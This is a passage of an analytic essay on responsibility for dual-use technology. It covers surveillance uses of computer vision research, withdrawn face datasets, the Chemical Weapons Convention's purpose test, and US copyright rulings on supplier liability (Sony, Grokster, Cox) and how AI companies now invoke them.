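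Luca Soldaini, who co-wrote the study, defended counting even benign applications. He told 404 Media that self-driving cars film passers-by without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. He is right about the footage, but the camera creates that problem, which would exist even if the car's detector worked badly.

Even if the study's proportions are about right, it doesn't follow that a particular author aims at surveillance. A law school teacher may only want to explain contracts, even if most of the school's graduates go on to work for large companies. The proportions are better evidence about institutions. If funders keep paying for research on tracking people, and companies keep hiring those who do it, they are choosing that work whatever individual authors prefer.

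An author's paper is usually better evidence of her purpose than the field's record is. If she tests her method on crowds filmed from above and scores it on finding the same person an hour later, readers can reasonably conclude that the method is meant for following people. Kalluri and her colleagues complain that calling people "objects" in papers disguises this purpose. The complaint is fair when every object in a paper is a person, but less so for YOLO, which needs one word for 80 categories.

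An author who has read the *Nature* study and publishes a better person-tracker can expect somebody to use it for surveillance, so she cannot plead ignorance. But if she does not intend that use, a restriction based only on her aims will still not cover it.

### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Joseph Redmon created YOLO as a graduate student at the University of Washington. He and Farhadi ended their 2018 YOLOv3 paper by asking what people would do with detectors now that they had them. They hoped people would use them to count zebras in national parks, but noted that many vision researchers worked at Google and Facebook and that the military funded others. A footnote disclosed that the Office of Naval Research and Google funded their own work. They said researchers should at least consider the harm they might be doing and think of ways to reduce it.

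On 20 February 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had given up vision research because he saw the impact his work was having, according to The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. He wrote that he had loved the work, but that the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore". *Code No Evil*, a news item on his decision, quotes him as saying that the technology has "almost no upside and enormous downside risk".

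Redmon was answering a challenge from Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, who wanted an example of a paper that someone should withhold because of its broader impact. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had just asked authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports the exchange. Grosse thought that predicting social effects was hard and that specialists should do it, which Redmon called a really bad argument. Kevin Zakka, a student at Stanford, said Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness. Others suggested that Redmon stick to something like medical imaging.

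YOLO remained available after Redmon left. Clark (2020) describes in *Import AI 201* how other developers had continued it by June 2020, and the name has since reached at least version 11. If Redmon aimed to prevent harm, leaving had little measurable effect. It did stop him from contributing to harm through new work, though later versions still built on his idea.

Redmon has since returned to the field, on terms similar to those his critics proposed. He discussed his thinking since leaving in *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (Redmon, 2026), a talk at a workshop on AI and peace. He now works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) on models that interpret satellite images for environmental and humanitarian groups. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which lists Redmon among its lead authors, describes the models. Conservationists use them to map mangroves and ecosystems. Anyone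 can download the models, but the licence restricts military, defence-related and extractive-industry uses.

That licence is a use restriction, and like others on files that have been given away, it is hard to enforce, because Ai2 would first have to find out about a breach. Some of the tests that Herzog and colleagues ran involve finding ships and estimating their length, which would also be useful to a navy. The resolution of the images may protect people better than the licence, because it limits what the models can do without anyone having to enforce it. Each pixel covers 10 metres of ground, so the models cannot pick out a person. Someone could still retrain them on sharper images, but would first need to obtain those images.

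### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Vision software learns from labelled pictures, so people who release a dataset are suppliers as well. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition benchmark with about 10 million pictures of some 100,000 people. They were all supposed to be celebrities, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the collection included people who merely needed to maintain an online presence. Microsoft removed the dataset from its website in June 2019, telling the Financial Times that the research challenge was over.

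That year, a group at Imperial College London was offering a cleaned version of the dataset for a competition, along with face-recognition models trained on it. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports this and used the Imperial copy in its own experiments, which were meant to examine a realistic system and inform the debate about how researchers collect faces. Such well-intentioned work also kept the dataset in circulation, as did the new collections that other researchers built from it to test whether face recognition is fair across racial groups.

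*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarises a study of three withdrawn datasets. Two of them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras, remained widely available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets. Within months of their withdrawal, researchers had used them hundreds of times in published papers. During the pandemic, some people added masks to the faces to help software recognise masked people. Altered versions like these often lose any warnings that came with the original, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).

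Open use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. Earlier researchers had found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used the dataset after its withdrawal, while *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022. But a search for a dataset's name will miss private projects, renamed copies and models already trained on the pictures. The same investigation found no relevant terms in the licences of the withdrawn datasets it examined. A licence could at least have required users to delete their copies if the supplier withdrew the data, which would have given the supplier some legal basis for complaint.

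Advice to users has become firmer since then. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) tells them to check licences and past uses before using a dataset, and warns that merely downloading some datasets can create legal liability. That should worry a university or a company with lawyers more than an anonymous developer. One proposal is for independent organisations to look after datasets throughout their lives, but they would need funding, and academics get little credit for that kind of work. Meanwhile, researchers are still collecting data. *More effort is needed to protect pedestrian privacy* (Zhang and Zhao, 2025) describes large datasets of pedestrians filmed in public without consent, for research on self-driving cars as well as on surveillance.

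### Trusilo and Danks on foreseeable uses in war

If developers can't control their work once it is public and can't plead ignorance, perhaps they should be responsible for the uses they could have expected. Trusilo and Danks (2024) defend this view for civilian AI that ends up in conflicts in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, much as Forge does for scientists generally. Trusilo and Danks leave out developers who set out to build security systems.

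They hold that people are morally responsible for the reasonably foreseeable outcomes of their actions, not just the intended ones. Suppose a machine will kill a stranger if you ever take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you do so without knowing about the machine, you are not to blame for the death. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

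Trusilo and Danks conclude that almost all civilian AI has foreseeable uses in conflict, because AI can improve so many other technologies. An ordinary camera drone with civilian image-recognition software can spot a target and alert a person, who sends a second drone to attack it. Ukraine has used Clearview's commercial face-recognition software to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. Civilian systems can also become military targets. If someone uploads a photograph of an armoured vehicle and a third party's software recognises and locates it, the other side has a reason to attack the systems involved.

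Developers of civilian AI therefore start out with some responsibility for those uses, but can reduce or even eliminate it by taking precautions. Trusilo and Danks propose three:

- **Capability testing.** Before release, panels of non-experts and experts try to do harmful things with the system. A developer might compare college students with experienced military commanders, to see how far the system makes up for missing expertise.
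- **Watermarks.** Developers hide a signature in the model's weights, and another in its outputs, so that investigators can trace a harmful system back to the model it came from.
- **Monitoring and reporting.** Developers watch for conflict-related use and share what they find through a clearinghouse led by government.

They illustrate all three with a disinformation campaign. Activists report fake material to the clearinghouse. A company finds its own watermark in the material and restricts access to the model, and its testers add the case to their list.

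These measures suit a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers better than a detector that anyone can download. Developers cannot monitor a detector on a drone, because it sends them no data. A watermark in the weights might help if soldiers recover the drone, but Trusilo and Danks acknowledge that investigators need access to the model, and the two knew of no such watermarks. If another team read the paper and trained its own network from scratch, that network would not contain the watermark. Testing is the most useful of the three measures for vision research, because it happens before release. The test would also need a group working without the software, because comparing students with commanders cannot by itself show how much the software contributed.

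### When almost everything is foreseeable

One difficulty with the argument is that if almost every civilian system has foreseeable uses in war, the developers of a zebra counter and a crowd tracker both start out responsible, and foreseeability does not distinguish between them. Trusilo and Danks mention the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what people do with hammers. They answer that AI is different because it multiplies the power of other technologies. That may make misuse more harmful, but it doesn't make it more foreseeable, since a hammer manufacturer can also be quite sure that someone will use a hammer to hurt another person.

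The best reply is that foreseeability determines which precautions a developer owes, and does not by itself forbid the work. Every driver can foresee that driving might kill someone, but drivers who check their brakes and slow down near schools are not reckless. Likewise, whether a developer is responsible depends on what she does about the uses she can expect. If she takes the right precautions, she may be blameless even though the army adopts her detector. Carelessness may deserve blame even if nobody ever adopts the detector.

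The more specifically a researcher can predict how her work will be used, the more demanding her precautions should be. If she expects only that someone will use a detector in a war, she can do little about it, but if she expects a border force to buy a version trained to find people under trees, she can question the customer or decline to make that version. Surveillance is an obvious next use for the crowd tracker, while the zebra counter would need new training data, and probably a new developer, before it could be used that way.

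This reply makes the principle useful, but it works best where good precautions exist, and those for published vision research are often weak. A developer could run the tests, add a watermark and write a strict licence without making a drone strike any less likely. She would still bear some responsibility, and would have to ask, like Uniacke's bartender, whether the benefits of releasing the detector justify the remaining harm.

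A researcher could release only part of her work. For example, she could publish the method but withhold the weights she trained on images of people, or release a model for hospital scanners but not the version small enough to fit on a drone.

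## The chemical weapons ban and its test of purpose

A company that sells chlorine, like a researcher who publishes a person-detector, supplies something useful but can't control what later owners do with it. Governments have restricted such chemicals by purpose since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty's 193 member states run an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty's history is probably the best evidence of how a purpose test works for dual-use materials, those with both peaceful and hostile uses.

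### A weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose

Article II of the treaty, as published by the OPCW, counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A holder therefore has to pass two tests, one of intent and one of type and quantity. A pest-control firm that keeps a cylinder of poisonous gas to kill beetles passes both. If the owner keeps the same cylinder to kill a rival, he fails the first. If he has forty tonnes of nerve agent, he fails the second, whatever he says he plans to do with it.

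The treaty permits four groups of purposes:

- peaceful uses, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as burning a poisonous fuel in a rocket
- law enforcement, including riot control

The treaty lists the permitted purposes and bans the rest. It does not define a "chemical weapons purpose", as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out. Google's 2018 clause instead named the banned purposes and allowed the rest. The difference matters when someone cannot explain why he has a toxic chemical, which would count against him under the Convention but not under a rule like Google's.

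The Convention also does not require anyone to decide what a stockpile is mainly for. If a state has a thousand cylinders of chlorine for its waterworks and sets one aside to drop on a town, only that cylinder is a chemical weapon.

A chemical's origin does not matter either. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin from a South and Central American frog. Chemists have also made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for painkillers. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), its head replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when somebody uses it to kill, whether it came from a frog or a laboratory.

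The older Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, has a similar test. Its first article, which the US National Academies reprint, forbids states from making or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes. That test does not include the word "intended", so read literally it might let a would-be poisoner keep a vial small enough for vaccine research, although nobody could claim that the treaty was meant to allow this. The chemical treaty avoids the problem by requiring both a permitted intention and a plausible quantity. It also has inspectors, which the biological treaty lacks.

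### Chlorine

Waterworks around the world use chlorine to kill germs, but it is also a choking agent that makes the lungs fill with fluid. It is on none of the Convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that inspectors watch most closely. A rule based only on which chemical somebody has would have to either ban chlorine for water treatment or allow it as a weapon.

The Convention treats chlorine as a weapon when someone intends to poison people with it, as happened in Syria. The OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that on 1 October 2016 a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita. The cylinder burst near the ventilation openings of a cave system and released chlorine, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name and affecting dozens more. The investigators assessed 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. They also studied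 corrosion in the cylinder and its brass valve, partly to test whether someone had staged the scene. The OPCW (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion about Douma, where a helicopter dropped two cylinders on residential buildings in April 2018. That attack killed 43 civilians, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

A more recent case shows why it matters whether the purpose that counts is the importer's or the user's. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) describes a France 24 investigation that found strong evidence of chlorine attacks by Sudan's army near an oil refinery in September 2024. According to ADF Magazine's *Evidence Supports Claim That Sudan Army Used Chlorine Gas Against RSF* (2025), markings on one barrel matched a shipment from India the month before, and the importers were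 supposed to use that chlorine to treat drinking water. Sudan's government has called American allegations of chemical weapons use "baseless" (Arab News, *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024*, 2025). In July 2026 it said it would cooperate with the OPCW.

If France 24 is right, the chlorine was an ordinary industrial product when it left India and became a weapon when the army decided to drop it. A rule that considered only the manufacturer's purpose would not have covered it. The Convention considers the purpose of each holder, so it can ban the attack without treating the exporter as a weapons dealer.

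### Evidence of purpose

The test of purpose is easy to apply after a helicopter has dropped a cylinder of chlorine on a town, but harder to apply to chemicals that are still in a warehouse. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), warns that governments cannot always agree on whether a programme is defensive, and so permitted, or offensive.

Quantity helps because judging it doesn't require knowing the holder's intentions. A laboratory testing gas masks might need a few grams of nerve agent, while an army planning to use it needs tonnes. The Convention uses one tonne as a threshold in defining a weapons factory. A plant can count as one if it makes a chemical that could serve as a weapon and that has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt from that part of the definition.

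But quantity is evidence of purpose only when a weapon requires much more of the chemical than the permitted uses do. Checking quantities works well for detecting an army preparing for war with nerve gas. It works poorly for chlorine, because a city's waterworks may have enough for many attacks. It is also a poor way to detect an assassin using epibatidine, because the amount that kills one person would look unremarkable in a research laboratory.

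Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look first. According to the WTO's summary, Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have used as weapons, or that pose a similarly high risk, and that have little or no other use. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with progressively more industrial uses. Member states declare plants that handle these chemicals, and the OPCW checks the declarations on site. In 2025 it carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, including 130 at plants outside all three schedules. Inspecting those plants is sensible because a chemical can be a weapon without being listed.

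The treaty binds states, so each state has to pass laws that bind people and companies. Canadian law prohibits anyone from making, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using a chemical weapon, or helping others to do so, according to Justice Canada. Such a law applies to hauliers and buyers as well as manufacturers. By November 2025, 131 member states had comprehensive laws and 62 had partial ones or none, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

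Tear gas shows what happens when inspectors can't check what a chemical is for. Police may use it on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. States must declare which riot control agents they hold, but they don't have to accept regular inspections, so the OPCW cannot verify that they keep the agents for policing. Its laboratories have confirmed the presence of the tear gas CS in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators collected near the front line. Members set a stricter rule for chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. In 2021 they decided that spraying these as an aerosol is inconsistent with the treaty even for law enforcement, so inspectors don't have to judge a police force's intentions.

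### What the ban has achieved

By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared. Few purpose-based restrictions have achieved anything comparable. But four countries remain outside the treaty, and the OPCW lists documented uses of chemical weapons in recent years, including in Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom as well as Syria.

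Syria joined the ban in 2013, declared an arsenal and gave it up, but hid part of its programme. More than 100 further locations may have been involved. In March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had found in its declarations were still unresolved. Inspectors made more progress after the Assad government fell in December 2024. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria's penalty for gassing civilians was mild. Members suspended some of its rights in 2021 and restored its vote in July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports.

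Enforcement also depends on other governments. The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation in Sudan on their own initiative, and by March 2026 no state had sent them a sufficiently substantiated request for one. In November, Sudan lost its place among Africa's representatives on the council examining the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

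Little of this trouble comes from the wording of the purpose test. Sudan denies the allegations that it dropped chlorine on people, and does not argue that doing so is a permitted industrial use, so the dispute is about facts. The objection that nobody can apply a purpose-based rule is therefore weak for attacks that have already happened, but stronger for secret research.

The complaint that the ban is ineffective is more serious. The treaty has worked best against stockpiles of purpose-made weapons, which inspectors can count and destroy, but they can't destroy all the world's chlorine before someone uses it as a weapon. A ban on nudification apps has the same problem with general image editors. The parallel is imperfect because Syria had also kept undeclared chemical bombs, so it didn't use chlorine simply because it had nothing else.

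### Applying the test to software

The Convention already has some bearing on AI. In 2022 researchers reported that a model built for drug discovery could be redirected to design toxic compounds. Anyone who made such a compound to poison people would be making a chemical weapon, even if no schedule listed it. The model itself is not a chemical weapon, because Article II covers chemicals, munitions and equipment designed for use with those munitions. The OPCW set up a working group on AI in December 2024, and the group's report discusses predicting molecular properties, among other subjects.

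A similar purpose test for AI could not rely on quantity. A single copy of an undressing program can serve a million customers, so the number of copies somebody has is almost no evidence of their purpose. Computing power is a rough measure of what a model can do, but it doesn't show what the developer wants.

Verifying destruction would also be harder for AI models. In January 2026 inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Officials said the cylinders had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that might have come from them. A deleted model leaves no physical remains to inspect and, as with the withdrawn face datasets, nobody can prove that the last copy is gone.

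The requirement that "types" be consistent with the stated purpose is more useful. Suppose a company says that its software counts shoppers. The software needs to be trained on pictures of people, but it doesn't need to match faces to names, and the company would struggle to explain why it had trained the software further on photographs of one ethnic minority. The company's advertisements and customer list are also evidence. If most of the buyers are secret police forces, counting shoppers is probably a pretext. US courts have drawn similar inferences from design and marketing in copyright cases. But most of the evidence would be on the company's computers, so a regulator would need the right to inspect training records, much as the OPCW can inspect a chemical plant.

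This kind of evidence is weakest for general-purpose systems, for the same reason that the quantity of chlorine is weak evidence of its intended use. A waterworks legitimately needs so much chlorine that one extra cylinder attracts no attention. The maker of a general-purpose model can likewise justify almost any training data.

The Convention bans every toxic chemical without a permitted purpose, a default that would also be too strict for most AI. It is workable for chemicals because "toxic" already excludes most of what people own, whereas nearly any capable AI system can do some harm. An AI law would have to begin with a narrower ability, such as undressing people in photographs, and then list permitted purposes. An exemption for protection would let a police laboratory copy a nudification app to train a detector. A ban on assisting others, like Canada's, could cover a company that sells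 shopper-counting software to a militia it knows is murdering people.

Duties on every holder carry over well to AI when people modify a system. Somebody who fine-tunes a downloaded general image model to undress women is like the soldier who loads a waterworks cylinder onto a helicopter. The law can ban the modified version without banning the original. But a man who asks an ordinary chatbot for the same kind of image creates no separate version to ban. The chatbot's purpose hasn't changed, so the law can only punish what he did with it or require the company to refuse such requests.

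## Recorders, file sharing and internet access: supplier liability in US copyright law

For four decades, US courts have been deciding when the supplier of a general tool is liable for what its users do with it. The clearest series of cases is in copyright, where the Supreme Court has considered video recorders, file-sharing software and internet access, and has arrived at something close to a purpose-based restriction. Judges apply it using the evidence the two sides bring to court, without inspectors.

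Anyone who copies a film without permission may have to pay its owner damages. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for someone else's copying, but courts have long held some suppliers responsible under a doctrine called contributory infringement.

### Sony's video recorder

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because people were using it to copy the studios' programmes. The studios sought damages and an end to sales, but nothing from the machines' owners. Each side surveyed several hundred owners, and both surveys found that most mainly recorded a programme to watch it once later and then erase it, a practice known as time-shifting. Many had also built up libraries of tapes.

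Sony won *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984) in the U.S. Supreme Court by five votes to four. The majority held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". It borrowed this rule from patent law, where a seller can be liable for supplying a part made especially for someone else's invention, but not for supplying an ordinary article with other uses. The majority worried that a copyright owner who won such a case would effectively control sales of the article. The two studios owned well under 10 per cent of television programming, and many other producers, including the big sports leagues, did not object to home recording. The majority also held that time-shifting was lawful even without the owner's permission.

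Sony had reason to know that some customers would copy unlawfully. The majority found no precedent in copyright law for holding a seller liable on that ground alone, and noted that Sony's only contact with users was at the point of sale.

Because the product need only be "capable" of lawful uses, nobody has to work out what it is mainly for. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, would have looked at how people actually used the machine, excusing the manufacturer if a significant portion of the use was lawful and holding it liable if virtually all of it was infringing. He reasoned that if nobody would buy a product for its lawful uses alone, its maker is "purposely profiting from the infringement".

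Blackmun also pointed out that recording broadcasts was the Betamax's intended use, not merely a foreseeable one. He was right, since Sony advertised the machine for recording "favorite shows". The judges disagreed about whether that intended use was unlawful. Proving a supplier's intent does not settle a case until someone has decided whether the intended use is unlawful.

### Grokster's internal papers

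Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The files never passed through a central server, so the companies could not see who was copying what. People downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software, and a statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90 per cent of the files on one network were copyrighted. The lower courts still ruled for Grokster and StreamCast because the software had lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare, and neither company knew about particular infringements in time to act.

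The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in June 2005. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Souter wrote that the Betamax rule stops courts from presuming bad intent merely because a company sells a product that some people misuse, but still lets them consider other evidence of intent. A company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. The copyright owner must prove this object by showing that the company made clear statements or took other active steps to encourage infringement. Lawyers call this kind of liability inducement.

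StreamCast's papers show that it planned to attract the users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service then at risk of being shut down by the courts. In one draft advertisement, the company asked where those users went "when the lights went off at Napster". Its chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued" because that was the best way to get into the news. Executives also tracked how many songs by certain artists were available on the network.

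There was less evidence about Grokster, but the company had arranged for web searches for "Napster" to lead people to its own site, and it sent users a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted music. Both companies advised users who emailed for help playing films they had downloaded.

Souter added facts that would not have proved intent by themselves. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast had blocked the internet addresses of people it suspected of monitoring infringement. Both companies also made their money from advertising, so they earned more the more people used the software, and most of that use was infringing. He explained in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement is not enough for liability if the product has substantial lawful uses. The lack of a filter could therefore support a finding of intent only alongside other evidence.

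The draft advertisements counted against StreamCast whether or not it had ever published them. Litigation gave the film studios a right to see StreamCast's internal papers, a right that outsiders did not have in the dispute over Project Maven. But such papers are most useful against companies that state their aims openly in them. A rival with the same business plan and a cautious lawyer might have left much less evidence.

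The justices disagreed about whether the software would have passed the Betamax test if its makers had behaved better. Justice Ginsburg, writing for three of them, thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal and wrote that even a large number of lawful copies could be a tiny share of the total. Justice Breyer, also writing for three, thought that roughly 10 per cent of the files were lawful. He compared this with the Betamax, where about 9 per cent of recordings were of programmes whose owners had said they did not object. He expected lawful file sharing to grow, and he wanted inventors to know in advance whether they could sell a product. Ginsburg replied that the studios' expert had lacked enough information to say whether the 10 per cent was lawful.

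Breyer accepted that Grokster itself might not want to develop lawful uses, but he thought this didn't matter because the rule exists to protect technology and not "the Groksters of this world". Under the ruling, one company may be liable for distributing a program that another could lawfully distribute. Thomson objected to double effect on the ground that a supplier's state of mind should not make this kind of difference. The ruling partly avoids her objection, since a founder who secretly hoped for piracy but took no steps to encourage it would probably not be liable.

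### Cox and the customers it knew about

By the third case, Sony had a large music business and was suing instead of defending. It and other music companies sued Cox Communications, which sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. They had hired MarkMonitor, which traces illegal file sharing to particular internet connections, and MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Cox says it responded to repeated notices with warnings and then suspensions, and that it could terminate a subscriber's service after 13 notices. In that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified in the notices.

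A jury found Cox liable both for contributing to its subscribers' infringement and for profiting from infringement that it could have stopped. It awarded the music companies $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court rejected the finding about profit and ordered a new assessment of damages. It upheld the other finding, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is enough for liability. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), decided on 25 March, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the remaining finding.

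All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. Justice Thomas, writing for seven, held that the provider of a service is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intention in only two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as Grokster and StreamCast did.
- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful uses.

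Cox had done neither. It had told subscribers not to infringe, and internet access has many lawful uses. Cox was not liable merely because it knew that some subscribers would infringe, or because it did too little about it. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have rejected an older test, under which a supplier was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

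The test for a tailored service uses capability as a proxy for purpose. If a product or service is good for nothing except infringement, a court may presume that its seller intends infringement. This rule would be weak against nudification apps, because a seller could argue that adults might use the app on their own photographs. Inducement would be a stronger ground, since most of the sites in the USENIX study openly offer to undress women, and a court could use that advertising against them.

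### Whether suppliers still have a reason to act

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's reasoning did serious damage. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting internet providers from this kind of liability if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The risk of losing in court gave providers a reason to adopt one. If knowingly serving infringers carries no liability, they no longer need the protection. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the protection would not do "anything at all" in future.

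In Sotomayor's examples, a provider may now sell a connection to a company that it knows runs a website containing only pirated material, or to a man who tells it that another provider cut him off after years of piracy.

Thomas answered that the 1998 law only created defences and did not make anyone liable. Under that law, a provider's failure to qualify for protection also must not count against its other defences. Thomas's reading of the text is fair, but it does not rebut Sotomayor's prediction about incentives. A provider that wants to keep a paying customer now has little reason under copyright law to investigate him, although it may keep its policies for other reasons and can still face liability if it encourages piracy.

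A further objection to the majority's reliance on the Betamax case is that holding Sony liable in 1984 could have taken the recorder away from millions of lawful users, whereas Cox could have cut off only a particular connection. As with the gun trader who recognises a murderer, refusing one known wrongdoer does very little harm to honest customers. The reply is that a connection often serves a family, a coffee shop or a college dormitory, so cutting it off would punish people who had done nothing wrong.

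Shared connections mattered to Sotomayor because they limited what Cox knew about who was infringing. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can infer intention from sufficiently specific knowledge. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. The law can treat him as intending to help with the shooting even if he does not want anyone hurt. Cox knew which connection someone had used to infringe, but not whether that person was a parent, a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of its customers were smaller internet companies with thousands of users.

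Her standard of knowledge seems rather strict for a single household. If a dealer knew that one of three brothers would use the family's next gun to commit murder, few people would excuse the sale just because he didn't know which brother. Her argument is much stronger for a dormitory or a regional internet company.

Her approach would also put a chatbot company in a weaker position than Cox. A company that runs the model on its own computers can often see each request and which account made it, so it would struggle to claim it knew only that someone was misusing the service.

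### What courts can prove and what they excuse

These cases suggest that courts can apply a test of purpose. Judges inferred a company's purpose from whom it advertised to, what help it gave, how it made money and what its executives wrote to one another. Such evidence is more reliable than a supplier's description of its product, and it works for general tools as well as specialised ones. Google's 2018 clause would have been easier to apply if the company had named evidence of this kind.

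The test's drawback is that it excuses suppliers who know about misuse and keep supplying. Suppose copyright's rules governed the company that sold people-detection software to a militia hunting villagers. The software has substantial lawful uses, such as counting customers in shops. Under the majority's test, the company would escape liability if it merely filled the order without encouraging misuse, even though it knew the militia's publicly announced plan. Under Sotomayor's approach, a court could infer from that knowledge that the company intended to help.

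Under this test, a company also gains very little from building safeguards. Thomas cited Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had discouraged infringement, so even a halfhearted programme can help a defendant. But a provider that does nothing also avoids liability, unless there is other evidence of a bad purpose. Legislators who want providers to do more have to write a safeguard duty into law, as the European Union has for AI that makes intimate images without consent.

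### Terrorist accounts and trafficked guns

The Supreme Court has been just as reluctant to treat ordinary business as aiding a crime in two cases about violence.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had helped the terrorist group Islamic State carry out an attack by hosting its propaganda and recommending it to users. The plaintiffs did not allege that the group had planned the attack on the platforms or received special treatment there. The justices compared creating a platform to creating email or mobile phones, and found no duty to cut off customers who used it for illicit ends. They also said that the plaintiffs' theory would make the companies liable for every Islamic State attack in the world.

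The recommendations were the hardest part, because promoting a video goes further than storing it. The algorithms matched Islamic State's videos with users in the same way as any other content. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the justices concluded that this did not turn "passive assistance into active abetting".

Mexico sued American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. The Supreme Court ruled against Mexico 9–0 on 5 June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025). Sotomayor recounts the reasoning in her *Cox* opinion. The justices had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales, and the manufacturers sold to distributors, who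 sold to the dealers. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels, and indifference to the illegal sales was not enough to make the manufacturers liable.

These rulings allow liability in more cases than *Cox* does, because a plaintiff can still win by showing that a supplier knowingly helped with a specific crime. They protect a trader who knows only that one buyer in a thousand will kill, but they probably wouldn't protect her if a customer had told her he planned to.

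### AI companies invoke Cox

AI companies began citing *Cox* within weeks. *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Nanonoble, a Singapore AI firm, used it in April to seek dismissal of Disney's contributory infringement claims. In July, the plaintiffs in a case brought by Advance Local Media, a news publisher, dropped their contributory claims, as others had already done, according to *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The post predicts that most of the remaining claims will be dropped too.

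A case against the chipmaker NVIDIA shows where the defence can fail. A group of authors say NVIDIA's software toolkit for building language models helped customers to infringe copyright in their books. In *Nazemian Supplemental brief re Cox Communications* (2026), they argued that *Cox* changed little for their claim. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform, like Cox's internet service. But the toolkit allegedly included scripts that found and downloaded The Pile, a dataset containing the authors' books, and prepared it for training. The court let the claim proceed because of those scripts, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. It decided only that the allegations were sufficient, so NVIDIA may still win.

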